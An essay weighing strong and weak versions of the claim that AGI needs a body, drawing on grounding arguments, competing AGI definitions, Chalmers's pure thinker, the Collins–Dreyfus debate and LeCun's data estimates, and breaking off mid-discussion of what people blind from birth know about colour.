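# Does AGI Need a Body? Strong and Weak Versions of the Claim and the Delay Each Implies

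## What it means to say that AGI needs a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about which tasks belong in that range, including whether physical tasks such as cooking do, and about how to build such a system. Some argue that the large models companies now train on text, images and computer code will never become generally intelligent, however big they get, because general intelligence needs a body. If they are right, AGI will arrive later than the progress of these models suggests. How much later depends on what "needs a body" means, because people have used the phrase for different requirements, some of which would not delay AGI at all while others would delay it by decades.

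### The scaling view and the objection to it

The argument that AGI needs a body is aimed at the scaling view, which holds that general intelligence will come from more data, more computing power and more training. The main evidence for this view is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers have the network predict each fragment of a vast body of writing from the fragments before it, and adjust its weights to make the correct prediction more likely. Predicting a chemistry textbook well requires something that works like knowledge of chemistry, so better prediction tends to bring abilities that nobody programmed. Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023)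 describes two camps, neither of which gives a body any special role. One expects LLMs to reach AGI by themselves, and the other expects reinforcement learning to get there, given complex enough tasks and enough resources.

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. Tan and Jaiswal count engagement with a "physical or virtual environment", so a simulated robot in a simulated kitchen would qualify. The boundary is still unclear. They say that people do not generally call game-playing programs embodied, although the characters those programs control move under a kind of physics. Where the boundary lies affects estimates of when AGI could arrive, because a simulation, unlike a physical robot, can run faster than real time.

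Tan and Jaiswal argue that a body matters even to a system that can already read everything, because a sentence gives one interpretation of a situation and leaves most of the situation out. "A person smiling" suggests happiness, which the onlooker only guessed at. A more factual description, giving the angle of the mouth, is unwieldy and still incomplete. "Pork belly can be eaten" leaves out the conditions that the meat is cooked and clean and that the eater has no allergy or religious objection. In their best example, a speaker who is asked whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, and why, must eventually appeal to the fact that people have eaten bananas of that shade without harm. This is a good point about where knowledge of bananas comes from, but the people who ate the bananas also wrote about them, so the example leaves open whether a learner needs a body of its own or only the reports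 of others who had one.

### Grounding

The banana example draws on an older philosophical worry about grounding, which is the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about. A child's word "horse" connects to horses in that the child can pick one out in a field.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unknown character using other unknown characters, so the learner never reaches what anything means. An adult might just manage it, as codebreakers manage comparable tasks, by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. In Harnad's view, a learner with no first language could not, and a purely symbolic program, which manipulates symbols by rules that depend only on their shapes, is in the same position. Harnad builds on the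 philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which Searle imagines following a rulebook to produce perfect written replies to Chinese messages without knowing any Chinese. Searle would understand nothing, and by the same reasoning, neither would a computer that followed the same rules.

Harnad thinks that proposing to attach a camera trivialises the problem, because most of the difficulty lies in telling horses from mules and donkeys. Harnad's solution builds meaning from the bottom up. Internal copies of sensory input let a system judge whether two things look alike. Learned feature detectors then pick out what separates horses from everything a viewer might confuse with them, and the name "horse" attaches to the output of that detector. Once a system has a stock of such names, it can learn more words from descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". A learner who can recognise horses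 and stripes can get "zebra" from a sentence, so only a base vocabulary needs direct contact with the world. The proposal requires senses and a learning mechanism, but has no evident role for limbs. Harnad has since drawn a distinction that does involve them. *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes Harnad's dialogue with the language model GPT-4, distinguishes a Turing test of verbal ability alone from a harder one in which the machine must also have a robot's sensorimotor abilities and ground its words in them.

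*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's argument targeted only symbolic AI, whereas Searle's also covered neural networks. Today's LLMs are neural networks, which Harnad proposed in 1990 as the part of the machine that would learn the categories. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) nonetheless extends the grounding problem to text in general, arguing that written words are as ungrounded as any other symbols. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold a similar view, which *Playing With AI* (2026) contrasts with the expectation that understanding emerges in large enough models. The extension seems fair for a network trained only on text, but it is much weaker for one also trained on pictures and video.

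The argument from grounding to AGI has a more serious gap. In Searle's Chinese room, the replies are perfect, and his objection is that nobody in the room understands them. The same objection could apply to a system that does every task a person can do at a desk. Concluding that an ungrounded system will never be AGI therefore requires the further assumption that it must eventually fail at something, which has to be tested by experiment.

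### Necessary, useful, sufficient

A body is *useful* for general intelligence if it makes the job easier. Touching a hot stove teaches a child about burns quickly, though a parent's warning can teach much the same lesson. It is *necessary* if the job cannot be done without it, as nobody can carry a cup across a kitchen without some means of moving it. It would be *sufficient* if having one were enough, and the robot vacuum cleaner shows that it is not: the machine senses, acts and gets immediate feedback from the furniture, and it is no closer to general intelligence for that. Only necessity supports the conclusion that models without bodies must fail. (Necessity has grades of its own: a body might be part of what intelligence is, a cause that produces it, or merely the only affordable route.)

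Advocates often shift between the three claims. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, presents embodiment as the foundation of general intelligence. It argues that an embodied system necessarily has agency, meaning that it acts intentionally on its own goals. This would make a body sufficient for agency, which the vacuum cleaner example makes doubtful. The survey adds that embodied agents are more robust and handle more diverse problems, which would make bodies useful. Neither argument, even if true, rules out a bodiless system that has goals and handles diverse problems.

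### How a definition can settle the matter

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed what is now called the coffee test: a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. If passing is a condition of being an AGI, then AGI needs a body by definition, whatever studies of minds or machines find. In a remark reproduced on the personal website Charcoal Design, Wozniak also reckons that making coffee draws on 10 or 20 years of a person's life, and that a computer doing it the same way would have to go through the same learning. This is an empirical hypothesis about how machines learn, and the test does not depend on it, because an engineer could train a system entirely without a body and then have it control a robot for the test.

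Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, take the opposite course in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They grade systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with skilled adults, and on generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. "Competent AGI" must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive (non-physical) tasks, including learning new skills. Physical ability adds to a system's generality but isn't a prerequisite for AGI. They concede, however, that building an AGI might still require a body, because a body may turn out to be necessary for acquiring the world knowledge behind some cognitive tasks.

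*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tests that psychologists give to people and weight ten domains equally, including reasoning, memory, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% counts as AGI. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure a mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. It scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a defect with no evident connection to lacking a body.

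The psychological theory they start from covers more than they include. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities in the theory, including tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities. The line between physical and mental abilities is also unclear. The speed domain includes moving a mouse pointer quickly, and one sample question on common sense asks what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. Tan and Jaiswal use almost the same question, about a glass cup, to show that people assume gravity, a hard floor and ordinary glass without noticing. A system that takes no physical action can therefore still need a good deal of physical knowledge.

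Other definitions fall somewhere between these. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". Plenty of that work is manual, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots, given that it closed its robotics division in 2021. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus once listed five tasks for an AGI. Four can be done at a desk, and the fifth is to cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen. Marcus is also one of more than thirty co-authors on *A Definition of AGI*, which does not include cooking.

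In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that no choice is neutral. Leaving out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work, and that ranking influences which systems people build. They find it especially puzzling that Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks, because a physical task is no harder to specify than a mental one. This criticism is reasonable as a point about what society should value, but another of their warnings is more useful for estimating when AGI will arrive. Discussing whether machines must copy human thought processes, they note that it is bad practice to settle an open empirical question by definition, and this also applies to the question of whether AGI needs a body.

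Suppose a future system can do any job a person can do through a computer but cannot make coffee. Morris and colleagues would have to call it AGI and Wozniak would not, even if they agreed on all the facts. By Wozniak's standard, AGI arrives only when both the mind and the robot are ready. Using two names would avoid this dispute. *Physical AI* (2026) treats "Physical AGI", a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, as a separate goal. Once physical tasks are set aside under that name, what remains is a substantive claim about minds, that even a system with only cognitive work to do could not become generally intelligent without a body or something that only bodies supply.

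### Would anyone believe in an AGI without a body?

Tan and Jaiswal also make an argument about how AGI will be recognized. No objective test for AGI is generally accepted, so a system will count as AGI only when enough leading researchers agree that it does. Neither superhuman chess nor high marks in law and mathematics exams persuaded them. Written tests of common sense might persuade some, but a written question simplifies the situation it describes. Tan and Jaiswal therefore believe that most discerning researchers will not be fully convinced until a robot learns and performs a broad range of everyday tasks in live, uncontrolled surroundings over a long period.

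As a forecast of opinion, this was plausible in 2023, when the models freely invented facts and did poorly on common sense. *A Definition of AGI*, whose authors include prominent researchers, is already a partial counterexample, because it sets a standard that a bodiless system could meet. More importantly, an unrecognised AGI would still be an AGI. If Tan and Jaiswal are right about their colleagues, researchers will take longer to agree that AGI exists, but AGI itself won't be delayed. The argument also doesn't address training, since it concerns only a demonstration at the end.

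### Moravec's paradox and the abilities of 2026

Much of the intuitive appeal of embodiment comes from an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so they feel effortless to people and are hard to reproduce. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so it feels hard even though it is not very complicated in itself. Moravec added that people can reason only because this older sensorimotor knowledge supports their reasoning.

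The paradox thus contains two ideas, and only the second gives a reason to think that desk work needs a body. The first predicts that machines will be able to do desk work before housework. The second is that reasoning rests on sensorimotor foundations. If so, we would expect machines without those foundations to reason badly.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so looking only at them makes the paradox seem true. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around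 2012, and Narayanan warns that robotics could change as abruptly. Narayanan also speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without the evolutionarily older abilities that support it.

Later results count against that speculation, at least in mathematics, where AI systems without bodies had solved famous open problems by December 2026. Models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An advocate of embodiment can reply that mathematics and code are unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check the result, and that the models inherited their foundations from human writing. Both replies are fair, but accepting the second means giving up the claim that the learner itself must have a body.

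Robots are well behind. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain surveyed them task by task in *Where Autonomy Works*, for the research group Epoch AI. Delivery robots and underwater inspection vehicles already worked commercially, and warehouse arms picked varied goods with over 99% reliability. Robots could fold laundry and tidy a bedroom in the laboratory, and had some success in unfamiliar homes. One company reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Cooking a simple meal was at an early research stage. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and in the best cooking demonstrations people had peeled and cut the ingredients beforehand. In the closest attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, the robot positioned planks of a single type and a person drove every screw. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and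 Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with objects, rooms and tasks outside the training data.

These findings are ten months old, and the field moves quickly. They show that robots were then far from meeting Wozniak's standard, and they fit the scaling view about as well as its rival. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that larger models widen what a robot can recognise or attempt, but that reliable action also requires the whole system to notice when events depart from the plan and to recover. However, most robots in the hardest tests run on large pretrained models. Several of these began as models of images and text, so learning without a body has turned out to be a good start for controlling a robot.

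### Three claims

Leaving aside physical tasks, "AGI needs a body" can mean at least three things. The data claim is that general intelligence requires training on sensorimotor data, meaning recordings of what a body senses and sometimes how it moves, no matter who or what collected them. The interaction claim is that the learner must itself act on a world and receive the consequences as they happen. The development claim is that the learner must start immature and develop through an ordered, continuous history of experience, much as Alan Turing suggested in 1950 when he proposed building a child machine and educating it.

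## What makes a claim of necessity strong or weak

People who agree that AGI "needs" sensorimotor data, interaction or a childhood can still disagree about how strong a need they mean. One may believe that no conceivable mind could do without it, while another believes only that nobody has found a more efficient method yet. These claims vary in at least five respects, and an argument that refutes a strong version often doesn't refute a weaker one.

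### Five ways a claim can vary

The kind of necessity claimed matters most for forecasting. A body is *constitutively* necessary if it is part of what intelligence is, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. It is *causally* necessary if intelligence could exist without a body but never develops without one. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a causal claim about people in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), where he thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never learn to think. A body is *practically* necessary if other routes exist but cost too much. A company that could in principle simulate a kitchen in full detail might still find it cheaper to buy a robot and a kitchen.

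Claims also differ in scope. Aristotle and Aquinas held that humans cannot think without having had senses, but they did not claim this of all minds, because they believed that angels think without any. A narrower claim might cover only machines that engineers build by present methods. An author's intended scope is not always obvious. In 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent", which sounds like a claim about every possible computer. Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, denies that Dreyfus meant to criticise all possible AI. On Selinger's reading, Dreyfus was criticising older programs that followed explicit rules, so his argument implies nothing about machines built on other principles, which may include neural networks. The sociologist Harry Collins, Dreyfus's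 main opponent on this question, replies in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (2008) that Dreyfus often spoke as though he meant future machines too.

The claim that a thinker must once have had senses is weaker, and more plausible, than the claim that it must have them now, because someone who goes blind and deaf late in life keeps on thinking. The Philosopher's *artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction* gives an example of the weaker requirement: people can imagine complex geometric constructions only because they first built up that ability from a bodily grasp of orientation and gesture. Chalmers discusses a hard case for any requirement about the past, taken from the philosopher Peter Unger, in which an exact duplicate of a thinker who has lost all senses pops into existence. If the duplicate can think, then thinking requires the state that a history of sensing produces, but not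 the history itself. No one can duplicate a person this way, but developers copy neural networks all the time. If a network became generally intelligent by way of a body, every copy of it would be generally intelligent too, without ever having had a body.

One can also claim that a body is necessary for all of intelligence or only for some of it. Sight seems much more necessary for fully grasping *red* than for fully grasping *two*. Needing a body for some concepts would delay AGI only if the tasks in the definition of AGI depend on those concepts.

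Lastly, people disagree about what counts as a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as presence in physical space. A simulated robot therefore has no body by their definition, though it has one by Tan and Jaiswal's. Others ask how little of a physical body would be enough. Collins, in *The New Orthodoxy*, suggests a minimum of a brain, a larynx and ears, or their equivalents.

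### A thinker with no senses

Chalmers challenges the argument that language models do not genuinely think because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. He calls the second premise the sense-thought thesis: necessarily, if a being thinks at some time, it was able to sense at that time or earlier. The thesis allows for a thinker that has lost its senses, but it covers every possible thinker and every thought.

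Chalmers is also lenient about what counts as sensing. Input from the outside world is enough, as is sensory experience or an image-like (analog) form of representation. Awareness of one's own limbs and organs counts too, and Chalmers thinks the argument works equally well if the thesis requires a capacity for movement along with sensing. The lenient standard for sensing makes the thesis easier to defend, but it undermines the other premise of the argument against language models, because text is input from the outside world and so language models already have a sense by this standard.

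To refute the thesis, Chalmers imagines a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery either. The idea has a long history. In the eleventh century the philosopher Avicenna described a man created floating in space, his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch, who would still affirm that he exists. The floating man merely has no chance to use his senses, whereas a pure thinker has none. Chalmers suggests starting with an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic, perhaps proving that there are infinitely many primes. The argument then goes:

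1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least on first appearances.
2. Whatever is conceivable in this way is possible, unless there is a *defeater*, a reason to distrust either the appearance or the step from conceivable to possible.
3. No good defeater is known.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

The third step needs the most argument. The defeater that Chalmers takes most seriously is a hidden essence. Just as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, scientists might discover that all human thinking involves some underlying state that requires senses. They might then identify thinking with that state, in which case a machine without it would be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". Chalmers doubts that the concept of thinking is so tied to humans, and adds that schminking would be on a par with thinking anyway. The second reply is enough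 for AGI, because a machine that could do every desk job by schminking would meet the standard of Morris and colleagues.

The other candidates are existing theories of mind. Chalmers separates each into a weak version about some thought and a strong version about all thought, and finds only the weak version plausible. Concept empiricists hold that concepts consist partly of sensory experience or representation. Externalists hold that thoughts consist partly of relations to the thinker's surroundings. Similar theories hold that thought consists partly of external tools, the body, or bodily movement. Psychologists, for instance, now mostly think that human concepts draw both on representations tied to particular senses and on representations tied to none, and in mathematics the evidence strongly favours the second kind. Lawrence Barsalou, a leading strong empiricist about humans, allows that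 an AI system might have concepts without any sensory basis. Chalmers helped to originate the theory that thinking can extend into tools, and he points out that the original argument assumed that some thinking does not.

Chalmers admits that these quick arguments are far from conclusive. The second step is also open to doubt, because people can seem to conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. An opponent could reply that anyone who imagines a pure thinker is imagining their own thoughts without the sensations, and that a body helped to form those thoughts. Still, the burden of proof now seems to be on anyone who says that arithmetic requires a body.

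Chalmers holds that a pure thinker could do logic and arithmetic, think "I think, therefore I am", and speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. He concedes that it could not fully possess concepts such as *red*, *painful* and *loud*, and arguably not *walking* or *dancing*. It would not know how to ride a bicycle, and it would understand space only as mathematics. It could not think of an object as "that one there", and it could probably have no thoughts about Barack Obama or water, because such thoughts require some causal connection to them. Language would remove many of these limits. A "pure thinker/talker", which exchanges words but has no other senses, could think about Obama after reading about him, as most people do, and could learn history and science from testimony, but it still could not fully possess the concept *red*.

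It is unclear how much this would reduce performance. Chalmers compares such a being to Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves, she sees red for the first time and gains a new concept. But if she is an ideal reasoner, it is not clear that she can now answer any question she could not answer before, though she may answer faster. Most definitions of AGI measure what a system can do, so an incomplete grasp of *red* would disqualify a system only if it led to mistakes.

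This argument does not show that anyone could build a pure thinker. A book containing a cure for every cancer is also possible, since it is just a sequence of letters, but knowing this does not help anyone write it. Avicenna's man appears "at a stroke, fully developed", and Chalmers's arithmetician also starts with its abilities in place, so neither case bears on whether a learner could acquire those abilities without a body. Chalmers's remark about a human born without senses shows that a body could be unnecessary in principle but still necessary for a baby. The argument is therefore strong against constitutive claims about all minds and all thought, but has almost no force against causal or practical claims.

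### How much body is enough?

Dreyfus's critics cited the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently, having learned from long conversations with her carers. The AI pioneer Douglas Lenat argued that if she needed so little of a body to master language, a computer could do it too. Collins agreed that mastering language takes little of a body, but not that a computer could therefore do it. He thought a machine would have to become a member of a society, and nobody knew how to bring that about.

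Collins thought that Dreyfus had confused individuals with communities. Dreyfus had said that lions, whose knees do not bend as ours do, would not share our concept of a chair. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces a 1996 passage in which Collins accepts this for a community of lions, but argues that a single lion cub that could converse and grew up among people would learn to talk about chairs as they do. In his view, the bodies of a community's members shape its language, but an individual can learn that language, and the understanding of the world that goes with it, from talk alone. Collins later named this kind of understanding *interactional expertise*. It does not include practical skill, and Collins accepts that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by discussing it.

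Collins and colleagues tested the idea with imitation games, in which a judge questions a real practitioner and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. Colour-blind people passed as people with normal colour vision. After nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins passed as one of them. The organisers of that game had banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to hide differences of style, so it tested fairly specific knowledge. The evidence from Madeleine is weaker still. Collins and Evans call Sacks's account unreliable for this purpose because he wrote it for a different one.

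*The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition* (Guo, 2026) recounts Dreyfus's reply that Madeleine had a body with an inside and an outside, could move, and shared in other people's emotions, none of which was true of a computer. He also thought that a person could talk exactly like a surgeon and still not understand surgery, because understanding it required being able to tell thousands of different cuts apart and judge which was appropriate. Collins answered that one can speak fluently about the value and purpose of the cuts without recognising any of them. They were setting different standards, and AGI probably has to meet some of both. Advising on an operation takes fluent talk, while recognising a cut in a photograph takes trained vision but no hands.

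Evan Selinger raised a more damaging objection in *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, a three-way exchange (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007). Selinger argued that the body is important when a person first acquires language, and asked Collins to explain how something without a body could ever learn to speak fluently. Guo similarly points out that the people in Collins's experiments had all grown up with bodies, so the experiments show only that someone who can already think can learn a new subject by talking. Guo also takes from the exchange an ideal test, which nobody should ever run. The experimenter would keep a baby unconscious from birth in a sensory-deprivation machine that let through only what Collins's theory allows, and Collins would have to teach the baby to speak fluently by talking to it.

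Collins conceded that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but said that the body Selinger's argument required was "a vestigial thing". He wanted researchers to study how the capacity to join a society declines as the body shrinks. Selinger and a co-author had already objected that this way of thinking treats the body as merely the sum of its parts, and Collins tries to answer them in *The trouble with madeleine*. Dreyfus thought that both men had a point but that Collins still missed the importance of bodily engagement for full understanding.

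Collins later conceded more, calling his support for Lenat "over-hasty" in *Interactional Imogen* (Collins, 2020). Cats and dogs grow up in human homes, surrounded by conversation, and never learn to talk. Madeleine did because she had a human brain, which had evolved together with human bodies. Collins therefore distinguishes three kinds of body. The individual body, such as Madeleine's, matters little. The species body matters because its evolution produced a brain that can learn language. The "generalised body" is the basic equipment that Madeleine shared with lions but that computers lack, including a sense of up and down, front and back, and gravity.

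The point about the species body is fair, but it implies only that something must take the place of evolution in shaping the brain, not that a machine needs a body. Collins accepts that a machine that mimicked a human brain might learn a culture purely from its members' talk. The generalised body is a more serious candidate for a requirement, but Collins notes that nobody in the dispute ever said how many senses it could lose before it stopped being enough. That makes it hard to estimate how long the requirement would take to meet.

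Language models have since changed the argument. In 2008 Collins wrote that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test unless it was somehow embedded in social life. Ma and Narayanan now treat the test as passed by models trained mainly on text. Guo regards those models as interactional expertise on a large scale. The models also seem to meet Selinger's challenge about fluency, although people with bodies wrote the text they were trained on.

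### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan agree with Dreyfus's followers that an intelligent system's symbols must connect to something beyond the symbols. Unlike most of those followers, they deny that the connection has to run through a body. They use five published definitions of intelligence to identify four properties: motivation, prediction, understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They say any agent with all four is intelligent.

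In their view, prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistical patterns alone, but having goals, understanding causes and learning from experience all require it. An agent with goals must rank some states of its world above others, and patterns among symbols provide no ranking. To understand causes, it must change things and see what happens. To learn from experience, it needs both a ranking and a method of reaching better states, which reinforcement learning has supplied in games such as chess and Go. In all three cases, the feedback must come from an environment with consistent rules, but that environment can be digital.

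They illustrate this with a language model that works online with tools and a memory and must earn a certain sum by a deadline. It might sell code fixes and small programs, track which pay best, and shift its effort to those. A cooperative human sets the goal and carries out requests, such as transferring money or passing a website's bot check, but contributes no ideas.

The argument has a gap similar to the one in Chalmers's. Showing that each property can occur without a body does not show that engineers can combine all four at a human level in one bodiless system. Ma and Narayanan also use "grounding" very loosely. They count human ratings of a model's answers as a source of it, and developers have trained models on such ratings for years. If intelligence requires no more grounding than that, the requirement would not delay AGI.

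Two of their concessions matter more for timing than their conclusion does. Responding to the objection that digital environments carry too little information, they grant that AI will probably arise *first* through embodiment, because a consistent simulated world is so complex to create. They also grant that a body may be "the only tractable way to model physical intuition", although a system could in theory learn it from enough images and video. Both are claims of practical necessity, and the second covers only one ability, which they do not consider essential to intelligence. The first fits poorly with their own example of the internet, which already exists and does not need to be simulated. In similar digital environments, models already complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

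### How the three claims fit together

A learner that satisfies the development claim usually satisfies the interaction claim too, and one that satisfies the interaction claim usually satisfies the data claim. This is because advocates of a machine childhood generally picture a robot that grows up by acting on its surroundings, and such a robot collects sensorimotor data as it acts. Learners that are not robots can meet one requirement without meeting the next, as these examples show.

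| Learner | Sensorimotor data | Acts and gets the consequences | Developmental history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only to predict text | No | No | No |
| Model trained on recordings from other people's robots | Yes | No | No |
| Agent that learns by operating software | No | Yes | No |
| Pretrained model that goes on learning in a robot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network that receives one child's recordings in order of age | Yes | No | Yes |
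| Program that grows up in a text-only virtual world | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robot raised from an immature start | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The software agent is the most important of these exceptions because companies are already building it. It acts, observes the results and adjusts, without a camera or a limb. If such an agent became an AGI without training on any sensorimotor data, the data claim would be false, but the interaction claim would survive. An AGI that had only ever watched recordings would disprove the interaction claim but not the data claim. An advocate can rule out the first possibility by insisting that the interaction must be physical, but this combines two claims, and both need evidence.

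### Which versions give a date

The constitutive claim, that a body is part of what intelligence is, does not by itself imply a date for AGI. Suppose a bodiless system can already do every desk job. Under this claim, it is not yet intelligent. Connecting it to a robot might fix that in an afternoon, or it might have to relearn everything it knows through the robot's sensors, which could take decades. To estimate when AGI will arrive, someone has to add a causal premise about how much the system must learn through its body.

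Causal claims are about what it takes to produce intelligence, so they lead to quantities we can try to estimate, such as hours of recordings, hours of action, or years of childhood. We can then work out a date from how fast a learner can get through those hours. Practical claims give a date by comparing the affordable routes to AGI and finding which would finish first. They also go out of date soonest, because a cheaper simulator or a more efficient learning method can make a route affordable that turns out to be the fastest.

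## The claim that general intelligence needs sensorimotor data

The data claim is the easiest of the three to satisfy, because the recordings can come from anyone's body or from any robot. Its supporters argue roughly as follows:

1. Text leaves out information about the physical world.
2. General intelligence needs that information.
3. No amount of text makes up for leaving it out.
4. So general intelligence needs training on sensorimotor data.

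Any single text leaves things out, as in Tan and Jaiswal's pork belly example. But a language model trains on millions of recipes, along with physics textbooks, accident reports and food safety advice, and one writer often mentions what another took for granted. The argument therefore holds only if all writing combined lacks some information that a learner could not infer from what is there and that an AGI needs to do its job.

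### Watching and acting

Ordinary video would satisfy a weak version of the data claim. A strong version requires action-labelled data, meaning recordings paired with the movements or motor commands that accompanied them. Footage of a hand knocking a glass off a table shows what happens when a glass falls, but it does not include the commands that moved the hand, so a robot cannot learn directly from it which commands to send.

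The best-known defender of the data claim is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He draws a similar distinction in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview about *world models*, which are systems that predict how their surroundings will change. An unconditional world model predicts the next state of the world from the current state alone, while a conditional model also takes a possible action into account. Planning requires a conditional model, because a planner has to compare actions that nobody has tried yet. LeCun accepts that a learner can still learn a lot from observation alone. Astronomers cannot move planets, but they learned to predict how planets move once they found the right way to describe the solar system.

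The difference matters for timing because the internet holds an enormous amount of video, and very little of it has action labels.

### LeCun's calculation

In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture at Brown University, LeCun compared the training text of a typical LLM with what a child has seen by the age of four. The model trains on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, at about three bytes each:

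30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 trillion bytes, or 90 terabytes (TB)

LeCun reckons that a person reading for nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through this. The child, meanwhile, has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. About two million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain, and LeCun assumes that each carries about one byte per second, which makes 2 megabytes (MB) per second in total:

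16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB = 115 million MB, or 115 TB

By this count, the child has taken in about 28% more data than the model. LeCun uses this comparison to argue that human-level AI requires real-world data.

The figures have changed a good deal since LeCun gave an earlier version in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
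|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 TB | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 TB |
| Rate through the optic nerves | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Child's total by age four | about 1,000 TB | 115 TB |
| Child's total ÷ text | about 50 | about 1.3 |

Part of the change arises because developers now use more text, but most of it arises because LeCun cut his estimate of the rate tenfold, which he had already done in the slides for a talk in September 2025 (LeCun, 2025). Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) assumes 100 bits per second for each fibre, while LeCun now assumes eight. Other estimates for both nerves together are only 1 to 10 megabits per second, and the lowest of these would give the child about 7 TB. Depending on the rate, the child has seen from less than a tenth of the model's data to more than ten times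 as much. LeCun drew the same conclusion from a ratio of 50 as from a ratio of 1.3, so it can hardly depend on the ratio.

A bigger problem is that bytes are a poor measure of useful information. At LeCun's average rate, a baby who looks at the nursery ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 16,000 full-length books. Each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before, and much of what does change, such as the flicker of leaves, teaches a child very little. Text is repetitive too, but far less so. Fridman raised a version of this objection in the interview, suggesting that language is already heavily compressed. LeCun replied that people do much of their thinking with mental models that have little to do with language, as when they picture a water bottle turned through 90 degrees. That is a reason to think vision provides something that text does not, but it doesn't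 make the byte count a fair comparison.

LeCun's own research strengthens the objection. He argues that an AI system should not try to predict every pixel of a video, because details like the texture of a carpet are unpredictable and irrelevant. He designs systems that learn to discard such details. If most of the bytes are worth discarding, their number is a poor measure of how much a child learns from seeing.

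The calculation does address the real puzzle of how children learn so much from so few words. A four-year-old has heard only a tiny fraction of the number of words that an LLM trains on. Years of watching the world may explain how children manage with so few, but so may evolved brain structure, and the calculation cannot show which explanation is right.

### What people blind from birth know

A child who is blind from birth receives none of the 115 TB and can still grow up to be a lawyer or a mathematician. Visual data on that scale is therefore not necessary for human intelligence. Blindness also allows a more precise test of whether words can make up for missing sensory information, because blind people can learn about colour only from others.

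Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* reviews research on blind people's knowledge of colour, which goes back to the 1980s. When researchers ask blind people which colours are most alike, their answers often correlate closely with those of sighted people, although they vary more from person to person. In a 2021 study, Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted participants to name a common colour for various kinds of object and to judge how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Sighted participants agreed with one another more about the common colours, but the two groups did equally well on the second task. Both expected two strawberries or two fire trucks to match, but not two books. They also gave similar explanations, citing growth and evolution for natural things and people's needs or tastes for manufactured ones.

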